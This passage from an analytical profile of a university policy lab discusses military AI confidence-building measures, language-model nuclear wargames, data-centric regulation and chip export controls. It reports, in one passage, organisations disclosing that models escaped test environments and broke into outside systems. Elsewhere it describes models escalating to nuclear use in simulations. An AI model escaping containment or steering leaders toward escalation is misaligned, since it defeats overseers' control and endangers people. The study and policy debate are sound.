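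The lab also has many ties to the government it is supposed to be free to criticise. It trains officials and has staff and leaders with government roles. In 2024 Gupta was deputy technical director for autonomy at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Napolitano was on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and on the board of RAND, which runs federally funded research centres. Reddie is a non-resident fellow at Livermore and Sandia, according to IGCC, and the Department of Energy's nuclear consortium has supported Reddie's research. The University of California has three affiliated national laboratories.

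In April 2023 the institute signed a research agreement with the FBI, which it described as the bureau's first with an academic institution. The institute listed the lab as one of the campus groups that would take part. The FBI agreed to support fellows at Berkeley. That August its staff came for three days of workshops on AI and data privacy, which included the oversight of simulations and wargames. The institute then planned similar partnerships with the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security.

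There is a good argument for such ties, because much of what the lab studies is secret or known only to people who work on it, and researchers with no contacts in the weapons laboratories or the Pentagon would make more mistakes. Officials are also more likely to read work by people they know. The drawback is the sponsorship bias that Reddie has warned of in wargaming. A lab that hopes to place its alumni in government and the national laboratories has a similar reason to avoid offending them, whoever funds it.

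Founders Pledge's argument does not cover AI companies. OpenAI's Geopolitics Team co-hosted the lab's February 2023 workshop, and Shoker, the proceedings' first author, now works at the lab. The institute describes OpenAI as a partner in the workshop and does not list it among the funders of Reddie's work. Napolitano also sat on a government affairs advisory committee at the chipmaker Intel in 2024, while lab researchers were writing about export controls on chips. Gupta and Reddie's 2023 article on those controls was about closing a loophole that let China buy powerful AI chips, which a chipmaker would not be expected to lobby for.

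Reddie's comments on a report by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 were also fairly independent. Anthropic had studied 832 malicious users of its models and found that many used advanced techniques. On the lab's podcast, Reddie called the findings unsurprising and noted that these attackers may have been more sophisticated than most to begin with, since they had all chosen to use AI. Others had presumably escaped detection. He still praised AI companies for starting to study how people misuse their products, and said the lab was working on forms of governance that could build on this.

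A podcast remark carries little risk, however. The lab's research on plutonium pits would be a harder test of its independence, because serious criticism of pit production would be aimed at the National Nuclear Security Administration. That agency is responsible for making the pits, set up the nuclear consortium and owns the laboratories where Reddie holds fellowships.

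## Published positions on AI, war and regulation

Reddie co-wrote his main publications on AI with colleagues at the lab, staff at OpenAI and others, so the positions in them are shared. Arms control and export law work best on things an official can count, but most of these publications start from the view that counting chips or measuring a model's size reveals too little about what an AI system can do or how people will use it.

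### Confidence-building measures

The February 2023 workshop with OpenAI was about foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the proceedings that August as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The 23 named authors include employees of Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, who did not write on behalf of their employers.

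The proceedings distinguish three ways AI could cause a crisis. In an accident, the system malfunctions, as when a model summarising surveillance data adds something that was not in the data. In inadvertent escalation, leaders or operators use a system badly and make a tense situation worse. Unintentional conflict comes from uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave, which makes it harder for states to signal their intentions. If an AI-guided drone crosses a border, for example, the other side may not know whether a commander sent it there.

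Their historical example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. In their account, the ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian, but said nothing because he trusted Aegis over his own judgement. Aegis later corrected the identification, but the operators stuck with the first one.

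Participants proposed seven measures and were frank about the difficulties.

| Measure | Purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Officials can explain who or what caused an incident | The other side may not answer, as China's military did not during the February 2023 balloon crisis |
| Incident sharing | Developers and states learn from failures and near misses | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident |
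| Model and system cards | Developers publish a system's uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to check them |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Governments can trace AI-made material to its source | Attackers can remove or forge watermarks |
| Collaborative red teaming | Parties probe a model together for dangerous abilities | Arms export law restricts some of the relevant information |
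| Table-top exercises | Rivals rehearse a crisis and learn each other's procedures | They are hard to organise where trust is low |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Labs pool examples of requests that models should refuse | Refusals cover only dangers already known |

One such measure is incident sharing, which airlines and hospitals already practise by reporting near misses so that others can avoid them. An AI developer or defence ministry would send its report to a trusted third party, which could remove identifying details and pass it on to other members, who would check their own systems for the same fault. Participants compared the third party to the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks.

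They left open what counts as an incident, why members would report one, and how members could show that their reports were accurate without exposing trade secrets or users' data. An incident might be the discovery that a model can help design a biochemical agent, or a large disinformation campaign that uses a model with no new abilities. Anonymised data, confidentiality agreements and audits help with secrecy but do much less to give members a reason to report. For example, a navy that reports a flaw in its targeting software may reveal a weakness that its enemies can attack.

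In the Lawfare article *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (2024), Shoker, Reddie, Alan Hickey and Leah Walker proposed that governments exchange the results of red teaming and of evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities and safety. They cited as precedent a Cold War arrangement for sharing information about missile launches, which Russia kept up even after invading Ukraine. Test results show how a model behaves without revealing much about how its makers built it. Other states are also more likely to believe a state that blames an incident on a fault it has already disclosed, though a state could use the same excuse for a deliberate attack.

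The article concedes that tests give only a partial view, because nobody can try enough prompts to find everything a model can do. It also says that states will take part only if they see the risks in the same way, and suggests that shared results could bring them to agree. This is a little circular, since states must agree to share before they have the results. The article proposes starting with the signatories of a US-led declaration on military AI. That makes agreement easier but leaves out China, which had responded to the declaration with its own proposal.

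AI systems are also harder to inspect than nuclear missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* how inspectors checked the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not mature enough to convince all experts.

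This is a serious objection to an AI treaty but a weaker one to confidence-building measures, which set no limits for anyone to check. Fujimoto and Benz themselves present such measures as an option while arms control for AI is premature. But a state that receives a rival's test results still has to take them largely on trust, whereas it can confirm a missile launch by satellite. Shoker and colleagues accept that adversaries may exaggerate or understate what their models can do, and they propose joint red teaming in response. This lets a rival watch a model directly but cannot establish that the armed forces use the same one. Hotlines look more promising because they need the least verification.

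The workshop left out cyber risks on the grounds that they deserved their own forum, but demands for incident reporting have since grown in that area. In October 2026, after several organisations disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into outside systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). It calls for an international body to record such containment failures, with compulsory reports that eventually become public. Its definition of an incident is narrow enough to use, since it is usually clear whether a model escaped. Compulsory reporting would not rely on goodwill, as the 2023 proposal largely did, but the letter does not say who would enforce it. The body would probably receive reports from companies long before it received any from armed forces, whose mistakes are the most likely to start a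 war.

### Language models as wargame players

In April 2026, Reddie and Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, responded to headlines about AI systems starting nuclear wars in simulations. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they argue that games between language models provide "data on large language models", not on people. Replacing the players with software removes the human judgement that the researcher set out to observe.

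Their main example is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

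At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts or demonstrations, in every game, and both sides did so in 95%. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the simulation's random accidents escalated it to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

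GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a deadline. It used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause of the difference.

The game's rules probably contributed to these results. The side that takes the more escalatory action on a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A consistently more restrained player therefore tends to lose. As with SIGNAL, comparisons within the game are more informative than the overall rate of nuclear use.

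Panda and Reddie suggest, only as a plausible explanation, that the cause lies in the texts that models learn from. The classic works of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat to avoid one. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter training datasets. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about restraint, partly so that future models can learn from it.

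The explanation fits a general lean towards escalation, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games while Claude, which presumably learned from much the same literature, did not. Payne suspects the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly. It may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, though a deadline could overcome that reluctance. Panda and Reddie misreport this hypothesis as a reason why models escalate. They also say that at least one side signalled in 95% of games, when the correct figure is 100%. Neither error undermines their main argument, but the first obscures evidence that later training can restrain a model.

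Panda and Reddie want AI to play a supporting role in wargaming. Before a game, models could draft scenarios and updates between rounds, prepare answers to players' questions, and check for inconsistencies. During play, they could help people think through an adversary's options or help the white cell judge an unusual move. Afterwards, they could sort through hundreds of pages of notes. Some of these uses are riskier than Panda and Reddie acknowledge. If training texts make models lean towards escalation, a model may also write scenarios with few peaceful ways out, or advise the white cell that a concession would fail. Human players would then be reacting to the model's bias.

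Their argument also needs some adjustment where AI advises real commanders. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that the US military used Claude in Operation Absolute Resolve and the Iran war, through the Maven Smart System platform. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that the Pentagon has awarded contracts of up to $200 million to companies such as OpenAI and Google. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence which options a leader sees.

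Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested what such advice might look like in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They put 151 scenarios to eight models and asked every version of each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of answers. By contrast, nuclear use was nearly universal in Payne's games, so the set-up matters a great deal. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts.

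Data on models are therefore relevant to war once leaders consult the models, but the data don't show how people respond to the advice. One officer may defer to a machine, as the commander near the Vincennes did, and another may ignore it. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) recommends experimental wargames in which only some human players have AI support. Panda and Reddie already suggest giving players AI assistants, so researchers would only need to choose at random which groups get them. They would still be studying people, as Panda and Reddie want.

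### Regulating data as well as models

Reddie's work on domestic regulation is also about what to measure. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker et al., 2024), which Reddie co-wrote with Napolitano and six others, argues that regulators pay too much attention to models and too little to the data used with them.

Several laws and proposals identify risky models by the amount of computing used to train them. This is measured in floating point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the EU's AI Act set one of 10²⁵. The paper cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Other rules count parameters, the values inside a model that training adjusts.

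Gupta and colleagues object that such thresholds are arbitrary and that better methods let developers do more with less computing. Small models can also beat large ones at particular tasks. Their example is image segmentation, in which a model marks out an object in a picture, a technique useful for assessing damaged buildings but also for choosing targets. The score is based on how well the marked region matches the correct one:

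score = area of overlap / total area covered by either region

Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 73.4 out of 100 on a common test. UniLSeg, from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, has about 170 million parameters and averaged 81.7.

The comparison shows that a size threshold can miss a capable specialist model. It is much weaker evidence about general ability, since PaliGemma handles a wider range of tasks and the paper acknowledges that performance tends to rise with computing, parameters and data. A regulator might reasonably use a threshold as an easy way to decide which models to examine first, knowing it will miss some.

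One piece of the paper's evidence on efficiency does not quite fit its argument. In less than a year, image-recognition models became more accurate while the computation they required fell by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. These figures must be for processing a single image, because training even small models takes more than 10²¹ operations by the paper's estimates. Using less computation per image does reduce the total for training, but that total also depends on how much data developers use.

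The paper recommends applying existing laws on personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified documents to training data. Developers would filter out dangerous material before training and document their datasets as they now document models. The difficulty is derivation, the paper's term for a model combining harmless facts into something new. Its example is a system that works out how to build a toy rocket from a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook. A filter could hardly prevent dangerous derivations without removing much of physics and chemistry. Users can also give a finished model data that its developer never saw.

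Gupta and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call current filters far from perfect. They also propose tests that account for both the model and its data, but they were still developing these tests. They ask regulators to add data to model-based rules, which is easier to defend than replacing one with the other.

### Chip export controls

Two months later, Gupta, Walker and Reddie made a similar case about hardware in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024). US export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips to China on the assumption that a country cannot build the best models without the best chips. *Whack-a-Chip* calls controls of this kind futile.

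Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. It matched or beat leading open models on several tests. According to Tencent's documentation, it was trained on Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that the rules then allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The H20 has more memory than the usual version of the restricted H100, which helps with large models. Tencent made up for the lower speed with software by building the model from many smaller "expert" networks, using shorter numbers that take less memory, and splitting the work efficiently across connected chips.

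Gupta and colleagues also tried to identify the chips by elimination, using Tencent's published code. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips and a number format that Nvidia introduced with its Ampere generation, which excludes older models. It also lets chips read each other's memory directly, a feature Nvidia reserves for data centres. This leaves the H20, but also restricted chips such as the A100 and H100. The claim that Tencent used permitted chips therefore rests on Tencent's word, and a company subject to export controls has a reason to make that claim. On the other hand, Tencent had openly reported using A100s for an image model that May.

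Chinese firms also got round the controls by stockpiling chips before restrictions took effect, buying them on the black market or through subsidiaries, and renting computing time remotely. The authors doubted that tighter rules would be enough to limit China's progress. They suggested that Washington identify the most harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for them, and train models on weaker chips to estimate what China could do. This would warn the United States about Chinese progress but would not slow it.

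The paper shows convincingly that the controls leaked. But it includes no estimate of what Chinese companies would have built without the controls, and "futility" is hard to establish without that comparison. The paper was also a change of emphasis for Gupta and Reddie, whose 2023 article was about closing a loophole.

In November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese developers' access to data centres abroad, one of the routes that *Whack-a-Chip* had described. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) report on the new rules. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip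 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

This forecast is attributed to unnamed sources and assumes a complete cut-off, but it still counts against the 2024 argument. If losing rented chips would double the time between releases, software has not made up for the shortage of hardware, and the controls may have seemed ineffective partly because chips could still be rented.

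The growing use of distillation in China, where developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, supports the other side. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that this could undercut the chip controls. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking distillation too. The News International attributes delays to GLM-5.5, a flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to both the chip rules and these blocks, so the delays don't show how well either works on its own.

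Reddie had already taken a more moderate view in a March 2024 article with Shoker and colleagues. They wrote that export controls on hardware could constrain the spread of language models but not stop it. The evidence from November 2026 fits that view better than the claim of "futility".
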